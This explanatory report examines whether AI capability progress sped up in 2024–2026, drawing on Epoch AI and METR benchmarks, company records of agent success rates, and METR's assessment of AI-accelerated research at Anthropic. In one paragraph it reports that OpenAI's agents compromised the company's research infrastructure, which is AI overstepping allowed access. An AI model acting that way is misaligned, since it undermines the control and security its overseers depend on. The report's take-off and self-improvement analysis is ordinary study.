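|---|---|---|
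| Straight line | *a* + *bt* | It stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and pace |
| Line with at most one bend | Two joined lines, or one | It changes once, if at all |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | It rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | It rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | It keeps rising, at a speed that depends on *p* |
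| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | It rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | It becomes infinite at time *t*₀ |

Reasoning models are the same as "thinking" models.

Epoch AI fitted these curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index, and results from WeirdML. The mathematics index combines several benchmarks, ranging from school competitions to research-level problems. WeirdML is a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

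Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted data left out of the fit, so that curves would not score well just for being flexible. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024 and measured the error of its predictions for the following six months. It then added the next data point to the fit, predicted the six months after that, and repeated this until the data ended. This method, called expanding-window cross-validation, penalizes curves that bend upward too sharply, because their forecasts soon overshoot.

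The researchers repeated the exercise with the data arranged in four ways and reached the same main conclusions each time. One arrangement used only models that set a record, and another used all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records to daily values, one by holding each record until the next and the other by drawing a straight line between records. The straight lines avoid a problem with a plain list of releases, which can make progress look faster when companies merely release models more often.

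Progress sped up on three of the four measures, compared with a single straight line through the data since 2023. Across these three, separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started above the older trend and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

Two straight lines describe a change to a faster, steady pace. A take-off would look more like the exponential or hyperbolic curve, where the pace keeps rising. The study doesn't rule those curves out, because several accelerating curves did almost as well as the two lines on each of the three measures. It is good evidence that progress became faster, but weak evidence about whether it was still accelerating in early 2026.

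A single straight line predicted WeirdML scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that labs have not trained them for such restricted conditions. But the data begin only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so any acceleration would be hard to detect.

Epoch AI also cautions that the three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers automatically in both fields, and companies have worked hard to improve their models there. Agreement between the three measures is therefore weaker evidence than three independent results would be. AI could have kept improving at the old pace in writing, law or management without changing any of these curves much.

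METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. Models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. This shows that the models were still weak at that kind of work, but a single result isn't enough to measure how fast they are improving at it.

### What could have caused the speed-up?

The leading explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. It works best when a program can check the answer, which fits the pattern in Epoch AI's results. According to Newsroom America, it has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

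Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek provide something close to an experiment, because it made its reasoning model R1 from the same pretrained model as V3, which it had released a month earlier. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 18% more training compute in total than V3. R1's time horizon was 27 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for V3. At a doubling time of seven months, that gain would normally have taken almost four months. The confidence intervals for the two models overlap widely, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but a small amount of extra training seems to have improved the model a lot.

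The ECI's bend falls in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. This gap may be partly statistical. Epoch AI's first analysis required the two segments of the trend line to meet, so the line couldn't jump when reasoning models arrived and had to steepen earlier to reach their level. Another part of the reason is that progress at the frontier was unusually slow in 2023. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), while the second-longest lead lasted little more than three months. Several models without long reasoning, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had also passed GPT-4 before o1-preview appeared. Still, every model that set an ECI record between October 2024 and late 2025 was a reasoning model, as Ho and colleagues noted.

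A second explanation is that models began using more computation when they answer. This is hard to separate from the first explanation because the two changes arrived together. R1, for example, gained both from its training and from writing more before it answered. If a model improves by producing ten times as much text for each problem, each answer costs roughly ten times as much. A company can do that once or twice before an answer costs more than customers will pay. Whatever part of the speed-up came from producing more text should therefore fade unless computation becomes cheaper just as quickly.

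Laboratories may also have concentrated on the skills that benchmarks test. Errors in the scores predicted by Ho and colleagues' formula provide some evidence of specialisation. Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. If all companies shifted their effort toward coding and mathematics in 2024, the ECI would have risen faster even if average progress across all skills had not sped up. The models would still have improved at coding, which matters a great deal for a take-off driven by AI research.

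In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attributes much of the recent gains to the software around the models, such as tools that run code and check the results. WeirdML allows no outside tools and showed no acceleration, which is consistent with his view but equally consistent with the gains coming from an emphasis on training for tested skills. Marcus also objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. METR also publishes a time horizon for an 80% success rate, which is much shorter but has followed a very similar trend, so the threshold affects the models' measured capability more than their measured rate of improvement.

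### Was it a temporary boost?

If reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, the speed-up may not last. Companies spent very little on this kind of training at first, so they could increase it enormously without raising their total spending much. They can't keep increasing it that fast once it takes up a large part of the budget. Early in 2026, some forecasters predicted for this reason that progress would slow that year and return to its old pace during 2027, with the time horizon doubling every seven months.

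Suppose a laboratory uses 2% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, and its total training compute grows 5x a year. If it raises the share to 10% after one year and 50% after two, its reinforcement learning compute grows 25x a year. In the third year the share can at most double, which would leave nothing for pretraining, so reinforcement learning compute can grow at most 10x. After that, it can grow only as fast as total training compute, 5x a year.

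Some companies may have used up most of this advantage by mid-2025. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's o3, released that April, used about a tenth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A slide at xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July implied that the model used about equal amounts for the two, though Epoch AI thought the true ratio was probably lower.

The best ECI score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 161 in June 2026, or about 13 points a year, compared with nearly 18 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Reasoning models arrived during that earlier period, so some slowing afterwards would be expected if they caused a one-off jump. At the pace before April 2024, the best score would have reached only about 157 by June 2026, and at the pace after April 2024, about 163. The actual score is closer to the faster pace, but an error of a few points in either direction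 would change the conclusion.

METR's data are clearer. On its newer set of tasks, o3 had a horizon of about 2 hours in April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours. That is three doublings, or one every four months. If the horizon had gone back to doubling every seven months, the longest would have been between 6 and 7 hours. This 8x growth is slower than the 17x a year that METR calculated for models since 2024, but Mythos Preview was so close to the limit of the test that its true horizon could be much longer.

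So the return to the old pace had not appeared by the spring of 2026, and the exponential growth that METR reported in November suggests that it still hadn't by the autumn. The forecast runs to the end of 2027, so it could still come true. Public models don't show a clear further acceleration either. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was always sceptical of the view that there was one step up at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but he considered it defensible for anyone looking only at released models. He rejects it once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, and on the company's own version of the index, AECI, its scores have risen about 1.9x as fast since October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

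Frontier scores could also have risen at a steady rate because two changes cancelled out. In 2026, the boost from reinforcement learning could have been fading while AI systems began to speed up research by about as much. The scores would look the same if reinforcement learning were still helping as much as before. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how much each company spends on reinforcement learning and how much its models improve as a result. Such data is limited, and Epoch AI had to work from a slide for Grok 4.

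## Do the scores measure what AI can do in real work?

Between August 2025 and June 2026, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 11 points. An 11-point rise does not necessarily represent the same gain in ability at the low end of the scale as at the high end. ECI scores come from a formula that estimates ability from test results. A different formula could fit the same results about as well and keep the models in nearly the same order, but change the distances between them, which claims about acceleration depend on.

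### Bending and straightening a curve

Suppose a developer releases one model a year and gives each of them the same test.

| Year | Tasks solved | Gain | Tasks per failure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | No figure | 2 | No figure |
| 1 | 60% | 10 points | 2.5 | 1.25x |
| 2 | 70% | 10 points | 3.3 | 1.33x |
| 3 | 80% | 10 points | 5 | 1.5x |
| 4 | 90% | 10 points | 10 | 2x |

Both columns describe the same results, but the share of tasks solved rises at a constant rate while the number of tasks per failure grows faster than exponentially. A company that pays for each completed task would care more about the share solved, while one that leaves the system running until something goes wrong would care more about the number of tasks between failures.

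Relabelling the axis can straighten any rising curve. If we replace each score with the date on which a model first reached it, 150 becomes August 2025, 161 becomes June 2026, and the best score rises by one year every year. In symbols, if the best score *s*(*t*) always rises, its inverse function *f* gives *f*(*s*(*t*)) = *t*, a straight line. Nobody would use this scale, but it keeps the models in the right order, and test results alone guarantee little more than that order.

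METR's data have the same ambiguity. Each time a model's success rate on METR's tasks rises by 6 percentage points, its time horizon roughly doubles, so the same results form a steep curve in hours and a much gentler line in percentages. Taking the hours literally leads to an odd conclusion. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. If capability were proportional to hours, those two and a half months would have brought more progress than all earlier AI research combined.

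### Hours, dollars and wins

The time a task takes a person at least means something outside the test, but it depends on the person. METR's own engineers did jobs from METR's code base about ten times as fast as the outside professionals it tested. Long tasks are also hard to time. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) described MirrorCode, a benchmark of long programming tasks from Epoch AI and METR. Opus 4.7 finished one of them in 14 hours at a cost of $251, and the benchmark's makers thought a person would need between 2 and 17 weeks. That range covers three doublings, or a year of progress at one doubling every four months. No AI system had yet solved the hardest tasks.

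AI ability can also be measured in money, which has meaning outside the tests. If a programmer costs $3,000 a week, the MirrorCode task was worth between $6,000 and $51,000 before AI could do it. Few customers would pay close to that afterwards, so the market value of the ability falls just as AI acquires it. METR (2026) has proposed an "expenditure horizon" for optimization problems that have no natural end point, such as finding ways to train a small language model faster. A scale based on spending can shift when wages or computing prices change, even if the models stay the same.

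The chance of winning is a good measure of skill in games. On the Elo scale used in chess, a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64% and a lead of 400 points means 91%, at any level of play. But the best chess programs now draw so often from the normal starting position that organisers start them from positions that favour one side to find out which program is stronger. Most work has no opponent, and even if judges prefer one model's reports to another's 99 times out of 100, the preferred reports may be only slightly better.

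### Two indices and one set of tests

The ECI, METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's mathematics index all began rising faster in 2024. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent measures, because the mathematics index uses benchmarks that also go into the ECI. Suppose two indices each average ten tests and have five in common. A jump of 20 points on one shared test, for example because its answers leaked into the training data, raises both indices by 2 points, so they seem to confirm each other even though only one test changed.

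Indices that share no tests can also mislead in the same direction. Many benchmarks from 2024 onward focus on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's set combines very short software tasks with longer ones, and the longer tasks may also separate models more sharply. On either scale, steady progress could appear to speed up when models reached the sharper tests. The ECI formula corrects for this by giving each benchmark its own slope, but the correction is reliable only if all benchmarks follow the same S-shaped curve.

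The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. WeirdML, a single benchmark throughout, showed no bend, as the explanation predicts. But Fithian's recalculation of METR's horizons suggested that correcting for difficulty would make the acceleration larger. The agreement between the ECI and METR is stronger evidence than one measurement alone, but weaker than two independent measurements would be.

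iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says that scores on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's figure is 14 points a year since late 2024. The two figures cover different periods and may be based on different sets of tests, so the difference between them is weak evidence that progress sped up.

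### Running out of hard tasks

In January 2026 METR more than doubled its supply of tasks that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. Within weeks, few of them were still hard enough to test the limits of Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called METR's benchmark "nearly saturated", although she works at METR and considers its tasks some of the hardest and best available. In mid-January she had forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, but by March she already thought that was much too low.

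Even so, she didn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. Its confidence interval spans more than three and a half doublings, which is more than a year of progress. If a model solves 28 of 31 long tasks, one more success would cut its failures by a third.

Fitting a curve to such data can lower a model's estimated horizon when its results improve. Counting every short task that Opus 4.6 failed as a success lowers its horizon by about a quarter, because the better results on easy tasks make the curve steeper, so it falls to 50% success at a shorter task length. METR warned in May that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the models in that range are the ones needed to tell whether progress is still speeding up.

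The longer tasks in METR's November update (Kinniment and colleagues) help, but its title still says that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reported that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the update's tests of judgment. Kapoor, the co-author of the essay on AI as a normal technology, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

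### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

Two AI companies have published records of how often their agents succeed at the work staff give them. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared these records with the benchmarks in November. He converted ECI scores into METR horizons using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. He then looked in the companies' records for the length of task at which agents succeeded 80% of the time.

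That length was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark estimates were roughly 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long. The figure in the original *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of a very fast take-off, was more than 100 times too high.

The OpenAI figures come from two reports. For *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier judged whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* followed in November with an updated method. Naam raised OpenAI's 80% figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, and found that the uncertainty in this correction didn't change his overall conclusions much.

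Part of the gap probably exists because the estimates assume workers of different speeds. METR's times are for a skilled programmer who is new to the project, and an expert who knows the field can be up to ten times as fast. Naam acknowledges that METR and *AI 2027* had both allowed for such a difference. If the companies' estimates assume an expert, this difference could account for a factor of 10, leaving gaps of only about 3x and 4x. The whole gap needs another explanation if they assume a newcomer.

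Benchmark scores may not reflect what AI can do in real work, most obviously because real work is messier. Benchmark designers favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while a researcher's request may be vague or depend on something a colleague said last week. Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

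The average success rate across such different jobs depends on the mix of tasks. With equal numbers of monitoring and coding tasks, the agents would succeed 52% of the time. With three coding tasks for every monitoring task, the same agents would succeed 38.5% of the time.

How much an agent can do also depends on how much human help is allowed. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that could, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An 80% horizon of 16 minutes and an intern that handles several days' work can both be accurate descriptions of the same agents, because the horizon requires high reliability without help, while the intern can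 be given direction along the way.

### Does a lower level mean slower growth?

If the horizons on the benchmark and in real work grow exponentially at the same rate, real work trails the benchmark by a constant amount of time. A gap of 33x is five doublings, so if both horizons double every four months, real work is 20 months behind. If the benchmark horizon doubles every four months but the real-work horizon doubles every eight, the gap also doubles every eight months, and the real-work horizon takes 40 months instead of 20 to grow from 16 minutes to 9 hours.

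Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon close a fixed gap, so his argument about the future depends on a second finding. He writes that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. This finding covers only OpenAI, because Google published data for only one period. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for that model, does support his broader view of how much AI can do, since it found that AI was automating some parts of AI research while people remained involved.

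OpenAI's November figures show growth at other success rates. From March to October, success without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months.

For each month, the table uses a logistic curve like METR's that passes through the two figures, with task lengths set at 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

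| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.0 hours | 8.0 hours | 4.1x | 3.5 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6x | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3x | 19 months |

With ECI growth of 14 to 16.4 points a year, the five-point rule predicts a doubling about every four months. On real work, growth was close to that pace at 50% success and far slower at 80%. The 80% row is the least certain, since it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data, but it supports Naam's finding. His conclusion holds for work that has to be reliable, but not for everything agents do at OpenAI.

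The rows differ so much because the curve became flatter, meaning that success rose more on long tasks than the curve implies it did on short ones. Some failures have little to do with task length. If a fifth of requests fail because the instructions are unclear or a tool is broken, even a model that never makes a mistake succeeds only 80% of the time, however short the tasks. Naam tried to remove such failures, but a small error in that correction has a large effect on the 80% horizon.

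The success rate an agent needs depends on how serious a failure would be. A company that wants an agent to handle customers' money needs far more than 80%. A researcher who can start several attempts and keep the best one may get by with 30%, if the best one is easy to recognise. By mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, according to iXBT. But TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, which makes extra attempts less useful.

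The mix of tasks was also changing quickly. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher used a little over $600 worth of agents a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Those changes could bias the measured progress upward if researchers learned which tasks suit an agent, or downward if they handed over harder work as the agents improved.

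In July, during Naam's June-to-October window, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down part of its training systems for a time and later moved work with its strongest model into a more secure environment. These unusual restrictions may have caused some of the slow growth over those months.

### What a famous proof can show

The mathematical results of 2026 avoid most of these measurement problems. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that more proofs were following quickly, including some from Google. A computer checks every step of a proof written in the language Lean, so its correctness doesn't depend on the choice of scale. Models also couldn't have memorised these proofs,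 because nobody had found them before.

The proof is very strong evidence about the level AI has reached. Anyone who reads Naam's 16 minutes as a limit on what AI can do has to explain how AI helped settle a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years. Much of the explanation is probably that software can check proofs. If an approach has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, 3,000 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, and Lean can pick out the correct proof. A researcher who receives 3,000 versions of an experiment plan has no such program and would have to read them.

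Single achievements are much weaker evidence about the rate of progress. The Riemann hypothesis can be proved for the first time only once, so there is no earlier result on the same problem to compare with. The length of the proof is also a poor measure of its difficulty, since Anthropic used Claude to shorten the Lean version by a factor of 229, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, for the same theorem.

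A cluster of proofs is better evidence, but a small cluster could still be due to chance. Suppose AI solves one famous problem in the first half of a year and four in the second. If each solution were equally likely to come in either half, at least four of the five would come in the second half 19% of the time. Some problems may also be similarly difficult, so that a steadily improving AI would solve several of them at about the same time, just as its scores would rise quickly on a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard.

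Companies can also produce a cluster of results by spending more on mathematics or publishing several at once, and they have little reason to announce the problems their models failed to solve. Measuring the pace would require a list of open problems chosen in advance and a record of every attempt and its cost. If AI then solved a growing share of the remaining problems each year on the same budget, that would be an acceleration that could not be attributed to the choice of benchmark.

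## Is AI speeding up its own development?

After eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR concluded that the company made about as much progress on its own benchmarks in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before. METR believes that AI's help with research is now the main reason. This is the most direct evidence so far of the feedback loop that a take-off requires, but it comes from a single company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

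### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal records on benchmark scores for unreleased models, gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, staff surveys, lines of code and spending on AI agents. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the evaluators did not try the unreleased models themselves.

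The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date most Anthropic employees got access to them. Three of these models finished training between July and October 2026. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

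METR's overall judgment also draws on evidence that it could not publish. Most project staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x. Beforehand, they had considered such an acceleration unlikely. Research has diminishing returns and relies on growing compute, so some other input would have had to grow remarkably.

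METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from companies adding training chips faster, which was the most obvious explanation that didn't involve help from AI. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this guess substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, AI would be adding 0.8 times the old pace and everything else 0.2 times. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

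### How firm is the 1.9x?

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions, for instance about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and got estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. This range means Anthropic made between about 13 months and almost three years of ordinary progress in a year. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

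METR's estimate was 1.4x when it included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR says this may be lower than its estimate for Anthropic because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. If a company gains 12 points in one year, 18 in the next and 30 in the third, its third-year pace is double the average of the first two years but only 1.67 times that of the second. METR thinks Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. AECI also concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. However, METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently and that AECI had sometimes understated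 growth in real-world impact.

### Could one big model explain it?

A single unusually good model can make a trend look steeper than it is. The obvious candidate is Claude Mythos Preview, which belongs to a new line above Anthropic's Opus models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's chart in several ways to test this.

If the apparent acceleration is a one-time jump with no change of slope, it should shrink as newer models come in. METR's current trend is about 29 AECI points a year, compared with an earlier pace of about 15. If one model had added 6 points at once and the old pace had then resumed, Anthropic would have gained 21 points in the first year, or 1.4 times the old pace, and 36 points over two years, or only 1.2 times.

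In its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.7x. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

A jump followed by a smaller change of slope fits better. Assuming a jump at Mythos Preview, dprkay found that the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change came ten weeks after an early version of that model. Both figures are within METR's confidence interval. The acceleration also remained without the Mythos models. The other models improved by almost 35 points a year, which dprkay suggests is partly because they were catching up by learning from Mythos.

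The cause of a jump is harder to identify. METR found no faster growth in training compute, though many people assumed that Mythos Preview was simply a much larger model. dprkay suggests that both could be true if Mythos Preview followed the compute trend set by Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 fell well below it.

### Did the reasoning boost reach Anthropic late?

Another explanation accepts that the slope became steeper but denies that AI assistance was the cause. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed it after METR's report came out, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. The argument goes like this:

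1. The best ECI score began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. Looking at each company separately shows that this was an acceleration of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not speed up then.
2. Anthropic's models sped up about 2x in late 2025. The change is visible in the public ECI, without AECI or unreleased models.
3. Each company's progress was roughly a straight line before its own speed-up and a steeper straight line afterwards.
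4. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were too weak.
5. Anthropic may therefore have got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year after OpenAI.

nostalgebraist adds that two successive doublings at the frontier would have made progress four times as fast as the original trend, and this has not happened.

OpenAI's recent record somewhat supports this argument. Its researchers also use agents heavily, so if agents had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, one would expect a second speed-up at OpenAI. Since August 2025, scores on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI have risen only about 1.2 times as fast as scores on Epoch AI's index have since late 2024, though the two scales may not be comparable.

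METR's finding on compute does not refute the argument, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without its total compute growing any faster. But Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, months before its trend steepened. A late boost would therefore have to come from a later expansion of reinforcement learning, and the data needed to date such an expansion are not public.

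METR's evaluators, who saw Anthropic's figures on reinforcement learning, partly agree with nostalgebraist, since they think causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Unlike nostalgebraist, they believe AI had become the main cause by October 2026. One Anthropic researcher quoted in the report favoured a cause other than AI, which Anthropic redacted. Two of the eleven researchers quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it probably the biggest factor.

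### Why 12x can become 2x

In October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR's figure for the company is about 2x. Both could be right, because staff productivity is only one factor in how fast models improve. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. But an experiment that takes an hour to set up may still take a week to run on the company's chips.

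In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated the productivity gain that the doubling would require. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Models improve through more training compute and through better methods, which get more out of the same compute. Let *s* be the share of the old pace that came from better methods. If compute keeps growing as before, doubling the total pace requires methods to improve *x* times as fast, where

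(1 − *s*) + *sx* = 2, so *x* = 1 + 1/*s*

Methods have to improve 3x as fast if they supplied half of the old pace, or 2.5x as fast if they supplied two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra combines them in a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that multiplies the inputs after raising each to a power. If labour and compute matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. Doubling or tripling that pace with the same compute would then require 4x or 9x as much labour, respectively.

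The required gain also rises over time, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra thinks it may be about 10x after several months of faster progress, though she is very uncertain. A 10x gain would be as if every researcher had ten days for each day that passed in the rest of the world. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate their work.

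Even the starting range of 4x to 9x depends heavily on quantities that only the companies can measure. If methods supplied 80% of the old pace, they need to improve only 2.25x as fast as before, which takes about 5x as much labour. But if compute matters more than labour in finding better methods, so that labour has an exponent of one third instead of one half, the same 2.25x takes about 11x as much labour.

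### How much can staff judge for themselves?

Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains with each new generation of models. The late 2025 figure comes from *wunan's Shortform*, which discusses a small survey of heavy users.

| When | Model | Reported gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Median 2x, mean above 3x |
| March 2026 | Mythos Preview | Median 4x |
| Mid-2026 | Mythos 5 | About 6x on average |
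| October 2026 | Best internal model | About 12x on average |

The table mixes medians with means, and a few very large answers can raise a mean a lot. Staff gave the October answers by clicking emoji in informal Slack polls. Infobae reports that METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains are different from company-wide gains.

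The best-known reason to distrust developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 open-source developers. METR randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Today's tools are far stronger, so the trial no longer shows whether AI helps programmers, but it still shows that experienced people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

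If tasks took 20% longer with AI but felt 20% shorter, the developers overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5. The same error would reduce Anthropic's 12x to 8x and its 4x to 2.7x. The size of the error may differ, but it would have to be much larger to bring 12x near 1x.

METR has not been able to settle the question with another trial because many developers no longer want to work without AI, so it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked separately how much faster AI made their work and how much more valuable. These can differ. For example, a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour may have saved two days, but without AI nobody would have spent two days building it. The median respondent reported a 3x gain in speed and a gain in value of 1.4x to 2x, depending on how the value question was worded.

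METR also examined seven people who reported gains in value of at least 10x on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not represent technical workers.

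Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered models up to Opus 4.6, also relied partly on a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of catastrophe from AI automating research. When METR (2026) reviewed the report in May, it criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that emerged later.

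Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that Anthropic should say exactly what it means by productivity and whether it believes its staff's answers. It also suggests that an outside group survey the company's employees and managers. METR's interviews partly did this, but the October figure still came from the company's informal polls.

### What eight times as much code implies

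Code output can be measured directly, without relying on people's estimates of their own speed. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic merged 8 times as much code per person per day into the company's code base as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much more research this represents. He stresses that the argument is his own and that others at METR disagree.

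If coding took up a share *β* of researchers' time before AI, and code output has multiplied by *M*, a Cobb-Douglas function gives the gain in a researcher's total output as

*U* = *M*^*β*

With *β* = 0.5 and *M* = 8, the gain is 2.83x. Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other half of the work 1.3x as productive, the gain would be 3.22x.

This formula assumes a particular relationship between coding and other work, such as planning experiments and thinking. Kwa therefore tried a more general formula, in which a parameter, *σ*, sets how easily coding and other work can replace each other.

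| Coding and other work | Code written per hour | Time spent coding | Gain per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to substitute (*σ* = 0.5) | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| Cobb-Douglas (*σ* = 1) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| Easy to substitute (*σ* = 3) | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The gain hardly depends on how well code can replace other work, because researchers produce eight times as much code in either case. If more code is of little use without more thinking, they will spend less time coding, so they must code extremely fast to produce that much. If code can replace other work, they will code almost all day, so a smaller increase in speed is enough.

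The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by the middle estimate, 1.83, gives 4.4x. Researchers also write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, and AI may speed up routine code more than important code. Kwa allows for some of this and estimates a gain of about 2.5x per researcher.

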